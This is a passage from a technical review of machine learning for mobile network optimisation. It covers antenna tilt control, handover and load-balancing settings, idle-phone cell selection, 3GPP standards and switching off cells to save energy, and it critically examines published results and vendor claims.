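Here xᵢ is the state in record i, aᵢ is the action and δᵢ is the loss that followed, such as the increase in the worse of the two risk scores. The "propensity" λ is the probability that the old policy would take that action in that state, and π is the probability under the new policy. Suppose the log holds 1,000 records of cells in similar condition: 900 with no change, 50 with an uptilt and 50 with a downtilt. For a new policy that always tilts up, the estimator gives each of the 50 uptilts a weight of 1 / 0.05 = 20 and every other record a weight of zero. The estimate is correct on average, but it relies on only 50 records, and a few from a public holiday could distort it. If the old policy never tilted up in that state, the log cannot be used to estimate the effect of an uptilt.

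The "direct method" instead trains a neural network on all the records to predict the loss from a state and an action, then chooses the action with the lowest predicted loss. Its estimates vary less between samples, but they can be systematically wrong where the model had little data.

Vannella and colleagues applied both methods to 309,435 records from real 4G networks, training on 70% of them and testing on the rest. Negative losses mean the risk scores improved.

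| Policy | Average loss, all test records | Average loss, equal numbers of each action |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | −0.0001 | −0.079 |
| Inverse propensity | −0.025 | −0.104 |
| Direct method | −0.103 | −0.138 |

The first column overstates the learned policies' advantage, because the rules score close to zero by leaving most antennas unchanged. In the second column, which gives the three actions equal numbers of records, the direct method still clearly outperforms the rules. The inverse-propensity policy has no clear lead, because its result varied by about 0.034 between random splits of the data, which is more than its advantage over the rules.

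Vannella and colleagues calculated these scores from the held-out records, without adjusting any antennas. They describe the inverse-propensity policy as tilting down where the coverage risk is high, which should normally make weak coverage worse. This may be only a labelling error, since the paper swaps its symbols for coverage and capacity in places, but someone would have to check before using the policy on a network.

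#### Safe policy improvement

Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues (2020), in *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also learn from records but restrict where the new policy may differ from the old one. The software counts how often each action was taken in recorded states like the current one. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the old policy. It may change the probabilities only of actions with enough records.

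Suppose the threshold is 10, and the data for one state contain 40 cases of no change, 12 uptilts and 3 downtilts. Downtilts fall below the threshold, so if the baseline tilts down 5% of the time in that state, the new policy must do the same. The other 95% can go to whichever of the remaining two actions has the higher estimated value. A very high threshold reproduces the baseline, and a threshold of zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning with no protection.

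The experiment used only a simulator, with 21 cells and 2,000 phones. The baseline was a set of rules taken from a real network. Using 100 recorded steps, the method raised the average reward from −0.219 to −0.151, which closed 87% of the gap to the best policy the researchers could find (−0.141). In the worst 5% of runs, the average rose from −0.309 to −0.224.

The results depend heavily on the threshold, but the paper does not make clear which one produced the best result. The text gives 10, while the table whose figures work out at 87% gives 100. With the rules as the baseline, performance was unstable as the threshold changed, especially in the worst cell. The researchers suggest this is because rules almost always take the same action in a given state, which leaves few examples of the alternatives. This is a problem for operators, whose records mostly come from rules.

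The same experiment shows why an operator should look at more than the average reward. The rules had a better average than the team's second baseline, a half-trained learner (−0.219 against −0.327), but the worst cell's reward was lower under the rules (−0.626 against −0.527).

#### The safety shield

Aumayr and colleagues let the learner keep learning while the network runs, but don't let it control the antennas directly. The learner and one or more baselines each propose a change, and a program called a safety shield selects which one to carry out. The learner receives the result even when the shield selects a baseline's proposal, so it can learn from that too. "Safe" here means only performing at least as well as a baseline.

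They tested two rules for making the choice. One uses a "state predictor", a neural network that has learned from past data how each tilt change affects the three risks. The shield runs it on every proposal and carries out the one with the best predicted outcome. This rule assesses each action individually, but the predictor can be wrong about conditions missing from its training data.

The "k-shield" picks the baseline's action with probability k and the learner's otherwise, without making a forecast. At first k is close to 1, so nearly all actions come from the baseline. In the final experiments, the software compared average rewards every two episodes, or training rounds, and lowered k by 0.1 if they had not fallen. The learner could therefore take over completely after about twenty episodes. The shield can still let a bad proposal through, because it chooses between the two at random.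 The published formula can only lower k or leave it unchanged, so it would not return control to the baseline if a new housing estate or a software update later made the learned policy worse.

In tests on a simulated network of 21 cells, both versions of the shield kept the learner close to the baseline during the early phase, when an unrestricted learner did the most harm. The learner was slightly ahead of the baseline from early on with the predictor, while with the k-shield it followed the baseline at first and overtook it later. The shield slowed learning a little. A predictor trained on data from a real network performed about as well as one trained on simulated data, but the antennas it helped to control were still simulated.

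Changing the tilt had no effect on the capacity score in any of the experiments, so Aumayr and colleagues left the score out of their graphs. The experiments therefore tested only the trade-off between coverage and interference, and the results cannot show how the shield would handle a congested cell.

### Searching in a model of the city

The controllers above adjust an antenna's angle by about a degree at a time. A planner can instead use a computer model of a whole district's radio signals to search for the best angles, then apply them all together.

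Bayesian optimisation suits searches in which each trial is slow. After each trial, the software updates a statistical model that estimates how well any untried configuration would perform and how uncertain that estimate is. It then tries a configuration predicted to perform well, or one whose estimate is uncertain enough that it might. The method normally works with about twenty settings. Benzaghta and colleagues had 96, the tilt and vertical beamwidth of each of 48 cells in a British operator's actual layout in central London, so they searched only a region around the best configuration so far. They enlarged the region after three successes in a row and shrank it after fifteen failures.

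The goal was to maximise the sum of the logarithms of users' data rates. On this measure, doubling one user's rate from 1 to 2 Mbit/s counts as much as doubling another's from 50 to 100, so slow connections still affect the result. The 10th-percentile rate rose by 120% and the median by 63%. These gains are over a 3GPP default that gives every antenna the same 12° downtilt, not over the operator's own settings. All the users were outdoors, and the signals were simulated by ray tracing, which models how radio waves reflect from and bend around buildings.

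Benzaghta and colleagues then added drones flying along four corridors above the city. The best configuration now pointed 22 of the 48 antennas upwards and raised the drones' median rate almost fivefold. The rate for the slowest tenth of ground users was 17% lower than when the search had considered only ground users, though still 82% above the default. An algorithm can find this compromise, but someone has to decide how much weight to give drones relative to ground users.

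#### Predicting coverage from phone reports

The results of such a search depend on how accurate its model of the city is. Qin, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Large-Scale Wireless Network Planning, Operation and Optimization*, build such a model from phones' routine measurements instead of maps of buildings. They trained their system, ChaRT, on more than a billion reports from 3,503 5G cells in one Chinese city. Each report lists the strength of the beams a phone received from several cells. During training, the software hides some of these values and learns to predict them from the rest and from the antenna settings.

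To forecast the effect of a new tilt, the user enters the new setting and hides all the measurements from that cell. ChaRT then estimates those measurements using the signals phones receive from surrounding cells. Qin and colleagues tested this on changes engineers had already made in the same city. They scored it by R², the share of the variation in signal strength that the predictions explain, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. ChaRT scored between 0.60 and 0.80 for five kinds of change, and the best competing method scored between 0.37 and 0.48. The effects of changing transmission power were the easiest to predict, at 0.80, and those of changing mechanical tilt were among the hardest, at 0.62.

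Even for power, the typical error was 4.4 dB, which is more than the 2.9 dB that the phone at the edge loses when the antenna is tilted down from 3° to 8° in the table at the start of this section. Errors may partly cancel out over many phones, but ChaRT gives a single figure with no reliable margin of uncertainty, so an engineer cannot tell which forecasts are reliable. Phones also send few reports from places with little traffic or weak signal, where a new coverage hole would be easiest to miss. Qin and colleagues recommend the model for screening candidate changes and say that closed-loop use needs live trials first.

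They also tested Sionna, the ray-tracing software used in Benzaghta and colleagues' London study, on entirely new sites in the Chinese city. It scored −0.71, worse than guessing the average. Ray tracing needs accurate data on buildings and materials, as well as calibration for each site, so it may do better elsewhere. But the best configuration in an uncalibrated simulation may not work best in a real network.

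#### Agents that propose antenna settings

Xu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Site-Specific Cell Shaping*, give the search to two agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a large language model from OpenAI. One agent proposes a downtilt and a beam shape for each base station, choosing from a library of 1,693 combinations that the antenna can produce. Conventional software rejects invalid or repeated proposals and calculates the results of the rest by ray tracing. The other agent examines which users gained or lost service, suggests a cause and recommends what to try next. The loop runs entirely in simulation for up to twenty rounds, without human involvement.

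A user is in outage when interference and noise together are stronger than the user's signal. On a Boston street with five base stations, the agents reduced the share of users in outage from 14.6% to 7.8%, while Bayesian optimisation reached 7.9%. In a standard research scene with four base stations, the agents left 1.6% of users in outage, about 64% fewer than Bayesian optimisation did. Two small scenes are too few to show which method is generally better.

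A drop in total outage can hide the fact that some users lost service. In one round in Boston, the agents widened the beam of one base station and narrowed that of another, which restored service to 39 of the 1,000 simulated users and cut off 26 others. Outage fell from 10.3% to 9.0%, so the software kept the change. Over the whole run, the 5th-percentile signal-to-interference ratio also fell slightly, from −2.2 to −3.0 dB. The goal counted only how many users were above the threshold, so weakening the signal of users already below it did not affect the score.

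The agents also did poorly with totals alone. In the research scene, Xu and colleagues withheld from the second agent the information on where users had gained and lost service, leaving it with only network-wide figures. Outage ended at 11.0%, compared with 4.1% without the second agent, so adding an agent that analysed only totals was worse than leaving it out.

### Tilt control on live networks

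Operators have meanwhile put learned tilt control into service. *AI*, an Ericsson article on two live trials, gives the most detail. In Málaga, the Spanish operator MásMóvil let a reinforcement learning system control the tilt of 127 of the 267 4G cells in the trial area. The system had trained in a simulator and kept learning from the live network. Its reward for each cell included the effect on the nearest neighbours. It made eight rounds of changes over five weeks, without engineers filtering them. Download speeds in the busy hours rose by 12% while traffic stayed similar, and congestion fell almost to zero.

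In the Swiss canton of Ticino, Swisscom wanted to reduce transmission power to make room for a new frequency band under the country's strict radiation limits. The software calculated new power levels for 100 cells in a detailed replica of the network, and Swisscom installed them without intermediate trials. Tilt optimisation followed. Power fell by 10% and download speeds rose by 12%. A second round brought the reduction in power to 20%, but the gain in speed shrank to 5.5%.

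These trials moved real antennas, unlike the experiments with safe policy improvement or the shield. But Ericsson sells the software and wrote the account. Ericsson reports that the trial team monitored the untouched cells in Málaga for comparison but gives no figures for them, so readers cannot tell how much of the 12% would have happened anyway.

The Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile has used learned tilt control for longer. According to Rakuten Symphony's *AI models in production* (2024), written by the operator's chief data officer, the system had been live for two years by April 2024 and adjusted antenna tilts daily, where engineers had done so weekly. The company also promotes it for reshaping neighbouring cells when one fails. The article reports a 25% improvement in spectral efficiency, the amount of data carried per unit of radio spectrum, but also says that efficiency rose by 17%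 at the start and has since doubled. These figures are inconsistent unless they refer to different periods or measures, which the article does not explain. The article is therefore good evidence that daily automatic tilting is workable but weak evidence of how much it helps.

More recent products also shape the beams of Massive MIMO antennas, which have many small elements that software can control separately. The AAS Cell Shaper, an rApp from Ericsson, uses reinforcement learning to set both the digital tilt and the horizontal width of the beam. IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon and Ericsson Advance AI-Native RAN Operations with Nationwide EIC Rollout* reports that, according to the two companies, a field deployment in the United States increased download throughput by up to 8.9% and upload throughput by up to 8%. IEEE ComSoc's *SoftBank and Ericsson-Japan achieve 24% 5G throughput improvement using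 AI-optimized Massive MIMO* reports a 24% gain in 5G throughput. These percentages are not suitable for ranking the systems because antennas, traffic and starting configurations differ.

### What the operator still fixes

Before any of this software runs, people have to choose its goals. They set the weights between coverage, capacity and quality, which determine which changes count as improvements and which the learner does not change. In its two rounds, Swisscom could have 12% faster downloads with 10% less power, or 5.5% faster downloads with 20% less. The better option depended on radiation rules and the plan for a new frequency band, and the software could not learn either from radio measurements.

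Tilt limits are a simpler safeguard. In the simulations by Aumayr and colleagues, the antenna could tilt only between 1° and 16°, in one-degree steps, regardless of what the algorithm had learned. An operator can set a narrower range for a cell that alone covers a stretch of road. Limits also reduce the side effects of tilt changes on other functions, since moving a cell's edge can make its handover settings unsuitable.

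Choosing an acceptable baseline is the least visible of these decisions. Safe policy improvement and the safety shield are both designed to perform about as well as the baseline, so if the existing rules serve a district poorly, the learned controller may do the same and still count as safe. Where the shield has several baselines, experts can set the weight of each in advance. Someone also has to choose how many records the learned controller needs before it can depart from the baseline, or how quickly it takes over control.

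Operators differ on whether a person should approve each change. Ericsson's catalogue lists two reinforcement learning and AI products for the same job. It marks a rival product from AirHop as closed loop, and Ericsson's own RET Cell Shaper as not closed loop. The RET Cell Shaper entry reports an 11% rise in download throughput in a heavily congested area. Although it is marked as not closed loop, the RET Cell Shaper is described as automating the whole process, including the tilt change, so a buyer would need to find out where a person has to step in.

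At the busiest times, people can hardly approve each change individually. T-Mobile's software made more than 11,000 automatic capacity adjustments in 12 cities during the 2026 World Cup (Tomás, 2026, *T-Mobile uses AI to reshape network investment and resilience*). *AI-RAN cases start to stack (Telco Diary)* (Blackman, 2026) describes the closed-loop systems at T-Mobile and Rakuten Mobile as working within limits set by people. Deutsche Telekom is extending automation across its network but still requires human approval for critical changes (Tomás, 2026, *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*). An operator with such a policy has to decide which tilt changes are critical. A one-degree change is easy to reverse on one antenna but could open coverage gaps in many places at once if applied to every antenna in a district.

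## Moving phones between cells and balancing load

Tilting an antenna moves the edge of a cell by changing the radio signal. Operators can also move the edge in software by changing the rule for when a phone switches to another cell.

### The handover rule

A phone with an active connection keeps measuring its own cell and the cells nearby. Liao and Bhattacharjee (2025), in *Compositional Learning for Modular Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Networks*, write the condition for a handover from cell A to cell B as:

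RSRP(B) > RSRP(A) + offset(A→B), throughout a set waiting time

The phone reports to A once the condition has held for long enough. A then arranges the move with B and instructs the phone to switch.

A larger offset in this rule means a later handover. 3GPP's formula has the same effect but splits the offset into several parts, some with the opposite sign. The 4G version, reproduced in Long Term Evolution's *LTE RRC Event A3* (2011), is:

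Mn + Ofn + Ocn − Hys > Ms + Ofs + Ocs + Off

M is the measured signal, and the subscripts n and s stand for the neighbour and the serving cell. Of is an offset for the frequency, Oc is an offset for the individual cell, Hys is a margin against fluctuations, and Off is a general offset. The total offset in the simple rule is Off + Hys + Ofs + Ocs − Ofn − Ocn. If Off is 3 dB, Hys is 1 dB, Ocn is 2 dB and the rest are zero, B must be 2 dB stronger than A. Raising Ocn, the neighbour's "cell individual offset", makes the handover happen earlier. Liao and Bhattacharjee use the same name for a quantity that delays the handover when raised, so an engineer who copies a value from a paper has to check its sign. All the offsets below follow the simple rule.

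Suppose a phone is in a car driving from cell A towards cell B at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). At the midpoint, the phone receives both cells at −95 dBm. Every 20 metres after that, A weakens by 1 dB and B strengthens by 1 dB. With an offset of 3 dB, the condition first holds 30 metres past the midpoint, where A is at −96.5 dBm and B is at −93.5 dBm. The waiting time then determines how much further the phone travels before it reports.

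| Phone | Waiting time (s) | Distance covered while waiting (m) | B's lead over A at the end (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the car | 0.32 | 9.6 | 4.0 |
| In the car | 5.12 | 154 | 18.4 |
| Pedestrian at 1.5 m/s | 0.32 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Pedestrian at 1.5 m/s | 5.12 | 7.7 | 3.8 |

The longest wait makes little difference to the pedestrian but is likely to end the call in the car, because the order to switch cells comes from A, and by then B's signal on the same frequency is drowning out A's.

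### Four ways to get it wrong

3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0*, the general description of the 5G radio network, defines three kinds of failed handover by when the phone lost its connection and where it tried to reconnect. In ping-pong, the phone switches back and forth between two cells without losing its connection. The corrections in the table follow from the handover rule.

| Problem | Trace in the records | Correction |
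|---|---|---|
| Too late | Link lost after a long stay in A; phone reconnects in B | Lower the A→B offset or shorten A's waiting time |
| Too early | Link lost during or just after a move from A to B; phone reconnects in A | Raise the A→B offset or lengthen A's waiting time |
| Wrong cell | Link lost during or just after a move from A to B; phone reconnects in C | Raise the A→B offset or lower the A→C offset |
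| Ping-pong | Successful moves from A to B and back within a short time | Raise the offsets in both directions or lengthen the waiting times |

Base stations have to work together to count these failures. The base station where the phone reappears sends a failure indication to the one that lost it. The phone reports the time between its last handover and the failure, and a configurable threshold separates recent handovers from old ones. If an earlier cell handed the phone over too early, the base station that lost the phone can pass the report back to that cell.

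The phone identifies the lost cell by its PCI, which other cells may share, so the indication may go to several base stations. Each checks whether it has a matching record of the phone. A single failure can also trigger the analysis twice if the phone fails to reconnect and then sets up a new connection. 3GPP specifies that the failure should count only once.

Ping-pong is easy to miss because every handover in it succeeds, so a cell with a high success rate may still be passing phones back and forth with its neighbours. 3GPP's *Monitoring of MRO performance* points out that this wastes network resources and harms service. If the two offsets between a pair of cells add up to zero or less, a stationary phone can alternately meet the conditions for handover in each direction. The sum has to be large enough to prevent ordinary signal fluctuations from causing ping-pong.

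Some lost connections have nothing to do with these settings. A phone entering an underground car park may lose A when no other cell could have served it, whatever the offset. *Through the Telco Lens* (Kalntis, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) studied handovers by about 40 million users of a European operator over four weeks and found that the type of device also affected the outcome. A cell's failure count therefore depends partly on which phones people use there.

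Correcting one failure tends to cause another, so an automatic function has to find a compromise in small steps, using failure counts and reports on successful handovers. 3GPP requires the operator to limit how far the function may move the handover point from its default and how soon it may change it again. The wait between changes gives the network time to settle and the counters time to collect enough handovers to judge the last change.

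### Moving the boundary to share the load

Load balancing uses the same offsets to move users off a busy cell. Suppose both offsets between A and B are 3 dB and A is congested. The operator lowers the A→B offset to −3 dB, so phones move to B while its signal is still weaker than A's. It also raises the B→A offset to 9 dB, because otherwise B would send them straight back. The sum stays at 6 dB, which keeps the protection against ping-pong. On the road in the example, both handover points move 60 metres towards A.

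The users who move get a worse signal. Without noise or other cells, a phone that receives B 3 dB more weakly than A would have a signal twice as strong as the interference in A, but only half as strong in B. Shannon's formula, log₂(1 + signal/interference), gives the most data that a channel can carry per second for each hertz of bandwidth. The limit is 1.58 bits in A and 0.59 in B, so the same download takes 2.7 times as much of B's capacity as it would of A's.

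Moving can still be worthwhile. If each cell has 20 MHz, with 40 active users in A and 10 in B, an equal share in A gives the phone at most 0.79 Mbit/s. As the eleventh user in B, it could get 1.06 Mbit/s. If B already had 15 users, the phone would get only 0.73 Mbit/s, less than in A. Moving would also slow down everyone already in B. The phone loses less signal quality by moving if the two cells use different frequencies, because A then stops interfering with it.

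Under 3GPP standards, a busy cell requests such a change by sending the other cell a proposed handover point, expressed as a difference from the current one, and the reason for it. The other cell accepts or refuses, and may reply with the range it would allow. Both cells must stay within the operator's limits. A busy cell can also hand over individual phones because of load. It marks these requests as load-related, so the target cell can refuse them when it has no spare capacity. The same methods can move phones off a cell before the network switches it off to save energy.

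Even an agreed change can affect cells further away. *Guaranteeing and Explaining Stability across Heterogeneous Load Balancing using Calculus Network Dynamics* (2025) describes a cascade in which phones leaving one base station cause unintended handovers at the next, and so on across the network. According to the paper, researchers have applied deep reinforcement learning to load balancing without establishing whether the balanced state is stable. An earlier model from the same group gave an exact condition for stability but assumed every base station was active and ran the same algorithm. A network with several suppliers, or with cells that sleep at night, does not meet that assumption.

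### From tables to modular agents

The early learning methods kept a table with a value for each action in each state. If a cell's load and its neighbour's load can each be low, medium or high, there are nine states. With three possible changes to the offset, Q-learning has to estimate 27 values. One system that Moysen and Giupponi reviewed learned the best load-balancing action for each load state in this way, while trying to limit the harm to handovers. Another adjusted handover settings as users' speed changed. But for a cell with six neighbours, the table would need about 1.6 million values, because there are 3⁷ load states and 3⁶ combinations of offset changes.

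Fuzzy logic reduces the number of states by blending a few rules. A load of 70% might count as half "medium" and half "high". If the medium rule leaves the offset unchanged and the high rule lowers it by 2 dB, the controller lowers it by 1 dB. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Joint Self-Optimisation Method for the Fuzzy Logic Handover Algorithm* (2020) combines fuzzy logic with Q-learning because experts traditionally had to write the rules and define the categories by hand. Q-learning then adjusts the rules based on results.

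Neural networks can estimate values for states that were not in their training data, so they need no table. But a network with a fixed number of inputs cannot serve both a cell with four neighbours and a cell with ten. In June 2025, Liao and Bhattacharjee proposed splitting the work between two kinds of agent, one that sets the waiting time for a whole cell and one that sets the two offsets for a pair of neighbouring cells. In their case study, a conventional agent for a cell with ten neighbours needs 127 inputs and 11 outputs. However many neighbours there are, the cell agent needs 13 inputs and one output, and the pair agent needs 28 inputs and two outputs. All the pair agents share one model, so experience at one boundary also improves decisions at others.

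Separate parts of the model predict handover results, whether speed and delay will be good, normal or poor, and whether lost connections will rise abnormally. Liao and Bhattacharjee used the model in two ways. One version trains by reinforcement learning. The other uses the model to forecast the effect of every small change, then makes the change with the best forecast. It tests five waiting times for each cell every hour and 25 combinations of offsets for each pair of cells every 15 minutes, and no offset moves by more than 2 dB at a time.

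They compared the methods in a simulation of 32 cells in Helsinki, with 12 days of training and two of evaluation. The default was a waiting time of 320 milliseconds with all offsets at zero. The first four rows are percentages of all handover attempts.

| | Default settings | Conventional multi-agent learning | Modular, reinforcement learning | Modular, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too late (%) | 0.93 | 1.22 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
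| Too early (%) | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Wrong cell (%) | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Ping-pong (%) | 21.23 | 16.37 | 18.10 | 17.37 |
| Average download speed (Mbit/s) | 29.62 | 28.61 | 30.05 | 30.14 |

Liao and Bhattacharjee report that the prediction method had 37.2% fewer handover failures than conventional learning, which had not finished learning after 12 days and caused more failures than the default settings did. Compared with the default, the prediction method reduced the three kinds of failure together from 1.75% to 1.28% of attempts, a cut of about 27%. The default is also a weak baseline. Its offsets are zero, so only the waiting time prevents ping-pong, and few operators would leave a busy network that way.

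The scoring formula lets some handover failures cancel out others. It takes the share of handovers that were too late and subtracts the shares that were too early or to the wrong cell, along with a fifth of the share that were ping-pong, with zero as the ideal result. A cell with 3% too late, 1% too early, 1% to the wrong cell and 5% ping-pong gets the same perfect score as a cell with no problems at all. Applied to the averages in the table, the formula gives −2.9% for conventional learning and −3.5% for the prediction method, so the method with more failures scores closer to the ideal. The reward also includes speed, delay and abnormal rises in lost connections, which may be why the agents still learned sensible behaviour. Adding the failures together would avoid the problem.

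Learning can also help with decisions about individual phones. *Machine Learning-Driven Anomaly Detection for 5G O-RAN Performance Metrics* (Azkaei, Joshi and Exarchakos, 2025) describes an xApp that flags phones whose data rate is about to fall well short of its target, and removes neighbouring cells with abnormal signals from the list of cells they could be moved to. The best model, a random forest, found 86% of the phones in trouble, and 86% of its warnings were correct. It took about 0.2 milliseconds to check 20 phones, well within an xApp's time limit. The filter removed 41% of candidate cells on average. The test used 10,000 stored reports from 20 users, so it could not measure how many failed handovers the shorter list would have prevented.

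### Phones that choose for themselves

An idle phone, one with no active connection, chooses for itself which cell to listen to, using parameters that each cell broadcasts. This choice affects load because the phone normally starts its next connection in that cell. If the operator spreads idle phones well across cells, fewer need a handover later.

Illian, Khalili and colleagues (2026), in *Cells on Autopilot*, describe the procedure. The phone first rules out any cell whose signal is below a broadcast minimum. What it does next depends on the priorities the operator has given the cells:

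- It moves to a higher-priority cell as soon as that cell's signal passes a threshold for a set time, even if its present cell is stronger.
- It moves to a lower-priority cell only if its present cell has fallen below one threshold and the other cell is above a second.
- Between cells of equal priority, it moves if the other cell is stronger by more than an offset plus a hysteresis margin.

In the Brazilian city of Petrópolis, the operator's values for the last case were 14 dB and 3 dB, so an idle phone stayed on its cell until another was 17 dB stronger. Engineers rarely change such values once set. Illian and colleagues compared two sets of values on 15 cells of a large Brazilian operator under roughly similar load. Within the same cell, download speed per phone differed by up to a factor of two between the two sets.

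#### CellPilot

CellPilot, which Illian and colleagues published in January 2026, uses reinforcement learning to adjust six of these parameters while the network runs. It observes the free bandwidth and number of active phones in each cell, and the share of all phones that are idle. It also keeps the last ten observations to tell rising load from falling load. The reward combines total data rate, an even spread between cells and the rate per phone. Training starts from the operator's existing values. The system does not adjust priorities, because changing one can move many phones at once.

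The researchers built a simulator from the real mast positions in Petrópolis and trained the system on 100 random arrangements of 500 phones. They compared the system with the operator's settings for the area and used public guides to fill some gaps in the data.

| Test | Gain in total data rate (%) | Gain in load balance (%) | Gain in rate per phone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cells, trained on 500 arrangements | 167 | 39 | 83 |
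| The same, with phones moving at 30 km/h | 125 | 39 | 62 |
| 48 cells | 82 | 3 | 41 |
| 15 cells, trained and run with changes every 10 s | 139 | 20 | 69 |
| 15 cells, trained with changes every second but run with changes every 10 s | 56 | 7 | 27 |

The last two rows matter for anyone planning a trial, because a live network may not be able to change its broadcast settings every second. A system trained to change them that often loses more than half its benefit when it has to wait longer between changes. Training it at the slower pace restores the benefit.

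Load balance hardly improved across 48 cells, although the researchers had raised its weight in the reward from 40% to 95% for that test. Illian and colleagues attribute this to using the same six values in every cell. The simulator also makes the task easier by using unobstructed radio paths during training and assuming that noise, not interference from other cells, limits the data rate. Interference is the main drawback of moving a phone to a weaker cell on the same frequency, so the gains could be much smaller in a real city.

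Illian and colleagues have not yet tried CellPilot on a live network. It needs no new equipment, since it only changes existing parameters, but it would have to collect up-to-date information on phones from many cells and reconfigure those cells while they carry traffic. They say this requires working closely with an operator, and that they are looking for one. The design also leaves out handovers, so a trial would have to check that phones do not settle in one cell while idle and move to another as soon as they connect.

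### What the standards cover

3GPP began studying machine learning for the 5G radio network in September 2020, as part of Release 17. *RAN3 Completes AI & ML Support Study*, by Centonza, a vice-chair of the group responsible, lists three uses: energy saving, load balancing and choosing which cell a moving phone should connect to next. The study ended in March 2022, and Release 18 then specified data collection and signalling for these uses. The Release 19 text adds two more: network slicing, which divides one network into virtual networks for different customers, and coverage and capacity optimisation. *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (Taksande, Kiran and colleagues, 2025) reports that by December 2025 3GPP was completing Release 19 and starting on Release 20.

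The specifications cover the information that base stations exchange. A base station can request a forecast of another's load, and reports on how phones performed after a handover and which cells they visited afterwards. It can send a prediction of a phone's route, but only to the next base station. It can also notify neighbouring base stations that a cell's coverage is about to change, including when and why, and cancel the notice later.

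Suppose base station A is filling up at 17:40. It requests a forecast from base station B, which predicts spare capacity for the next 15 minutes. A's model selects twelve phones near the boundary, and A hands them over to B. B then reports the data rates they received, which A can use to improve its model. The two base stations can come from different manufacturers because the messages have a standard format.

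The standard does not cover how B made its forecast or why A chose those twelve phones. 3GPP leaves algorithms and models to the manufacturers, which Centonza says is meant to preserve competition. Base stations do not exchange figures on how well their models perform, so A does not learn how often B's forecasts are wrong. The messages also do not indicate whether the receiver will use a figure to make a decision or to check an earlier one. The model may be trained in the management system or the base station, but it always makes its decisions in the base station.

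An operator investigating one of those handovers can therefore recover the phone's measurements, B's forecast and the data rate afterwards, if it has kept them. It can also compare forecasts with the actual load to find which base stations forecast poorly. How much it can learn about why the model picked a particular phone depends on what the manufacturer records and will disclose. The purchase contract should therefore cover at least the model's version, the inputs it used and the options it rejected.

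The version matters because a network may run several. 3GPP's *AI/ML management use cases and requirements* gives the example of one model trained for a city centre, where users move at no more than 30 km/h, and another for the countryside. It also notes that operators need to know which versions are available. A model trained on slow city traffic could easily hand phones over too late beside a motorway, and the failure counters alone would not show that someone had installed the wrong model.

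Manufacturers may also offer explanations of their models' decisions. Azkaei and colleagues, for example, found that their models relied most on the share of radio capacity in use and the ratio of signal to interference. Engineers can use such a ranking to check that a model responds to plausible causes. But the ranking is averaged over thousands of reports, so it cannot explain why a particular phone was moved at a particular time.

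## Switching cells off to save energy

Moving phones to other cells can also empty a cell so that the operator can turn it off. Cell switch-off means deliberately turning off a cell or part of its equipment to save energy. Energy makes up about 29% of the annual running costs of the Indian operator Airtel's network, according to *Bharti Airtel*, a case study by the mobile operators' association GSMA. The radio network accounts for about 80% of that.

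### Why an almost idle cell draws so much power

Operators build networks for the busiest hours, so most cells have capacity to spare. *Holistic Energy Performance Management* (Masoudi, Ganjalizadeh and colleagues at Ericsson, 2026) reports that the average 4G cell in Europe uses about 20% of its radio capacity and early 5G cells used less than 6%. Power use falls less steeply than traffic. In the laboratory, a radio unit with no traffic draws about half as much power as one at full load. Across a whole network, where cells rarely fill up at the same time, traffic adds only about 10% to energy use.

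An empty cell still has to broadcast the signals that let phones find it, so its amplifier and circuits stay on. The hardware measured for *Towards Energy- and QoS-aware Load Balancing for 5G Advanced* (2025) drew 769 watts per site: 649 for the power amplifier, 70 for cooling and 50 for the control electronics. 5G allows gaps of up to 160 milliseconds between some of the compulsory signals, compared with 20 in 4G, which leaves more time for sleep.

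### Sleep modes

Deeper sleep saves more power, but the radio takes longer to wake. The table follows Masoudi and colleagues. The percentages for micro and deep sleep come from a 3GPP power model and compare the sleeping radio with one that is on but has nothing to send.

| Mode | What stops | Saving | Time to wake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro sleep | Amplifiers, for about 71 microseconds between symbols, the shortest units of transmission | About 23% | Microseconds |
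| Light sleep | More of the radio and processing circuits, for 1–5 ms | Between micro and deep sleep | Milliseconds |
| Antenna-branch sleep | 32 or 48 of the 64 transmitting branches in a Massive MIMO radio | Depends on the number of branches | Milliseconds to seconds |
| Carrier switch-off | All traffic on one frequency, then most of the hardware | Up to 90% of the carrier's power | Under 10 ms at first, longer once the hardware is in deep sleep |
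| Deep sleep | Nearly everything except timing circuits | About 99% | 10–50 ms or more |

Manufacturers may choose a baseline that makes savings look larger. Nokia's *Breaking the Energy Curve for The AI Supercycle* (2026) advertises a cut of more than 95% for its deepest sleep mode, compared with periods when the radio is active. In the 3GPP model, a transmitter's power falls by 40% when it runs out of data to send, even without a sleep mode, so a comparison with active periods includes savings that sleep did not produce.

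Traffic arrives in bursts, so even a quiet cell may lack gaps long enough for deep sleep. Masoudi and colleagues simulated a scheduler that delays non-urgent data by up to 60 milliseconds and then sends it all at once. With the cell at 6.5% of capacity, this cut power use by 58% without changing data rates. That figure assumes perfect prediction of which gaps will be long enough. Spacing out the compulsory signals without delaying data saved at most 2%. At 25% of capacity, the scheduler's average data rate held up, but the lowest fell from 0.66 to 0.26 Mbit/s.

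### The decision, step by step

Switching off a carrier for minutes or hours affects more users than a pause between symbols, so the network has to prepare for it. Operators divide cells into two layers, which *ComBO* (2026) describes. Coverage cells use lower frequencies, reach further and stay on. Capacity cells use higher frequencies, usually from the same mast, and can sleep when demand is low. The decision then runs as follows:

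1. **Forecast.** The software predicts the load of each cell in the sector for the next quarter of an hour or longer.
2. **Check the cover.** It adds the capacity cell's load to the coverage cell's. If the two have equal bandwidth and loads of 8% and 20%, the coverage cell will be at about 28%. Phones' measurements show whether they receive the coverage cell strongly enough.
3. **Move the users.** The capacity cell hands its phones over to the cells that will stay on.
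4. **Switch off.** The network records that the cell is off on purpose, so that fault detection does not mistake it for a failed one.
5. **Watch.** The base station monitors the coverage cell's load, and the management system monitors service quality there and in neighbouring cells.
6. **Wake.** When the load passes a threshold, the capacity cell restarts and takes users back.

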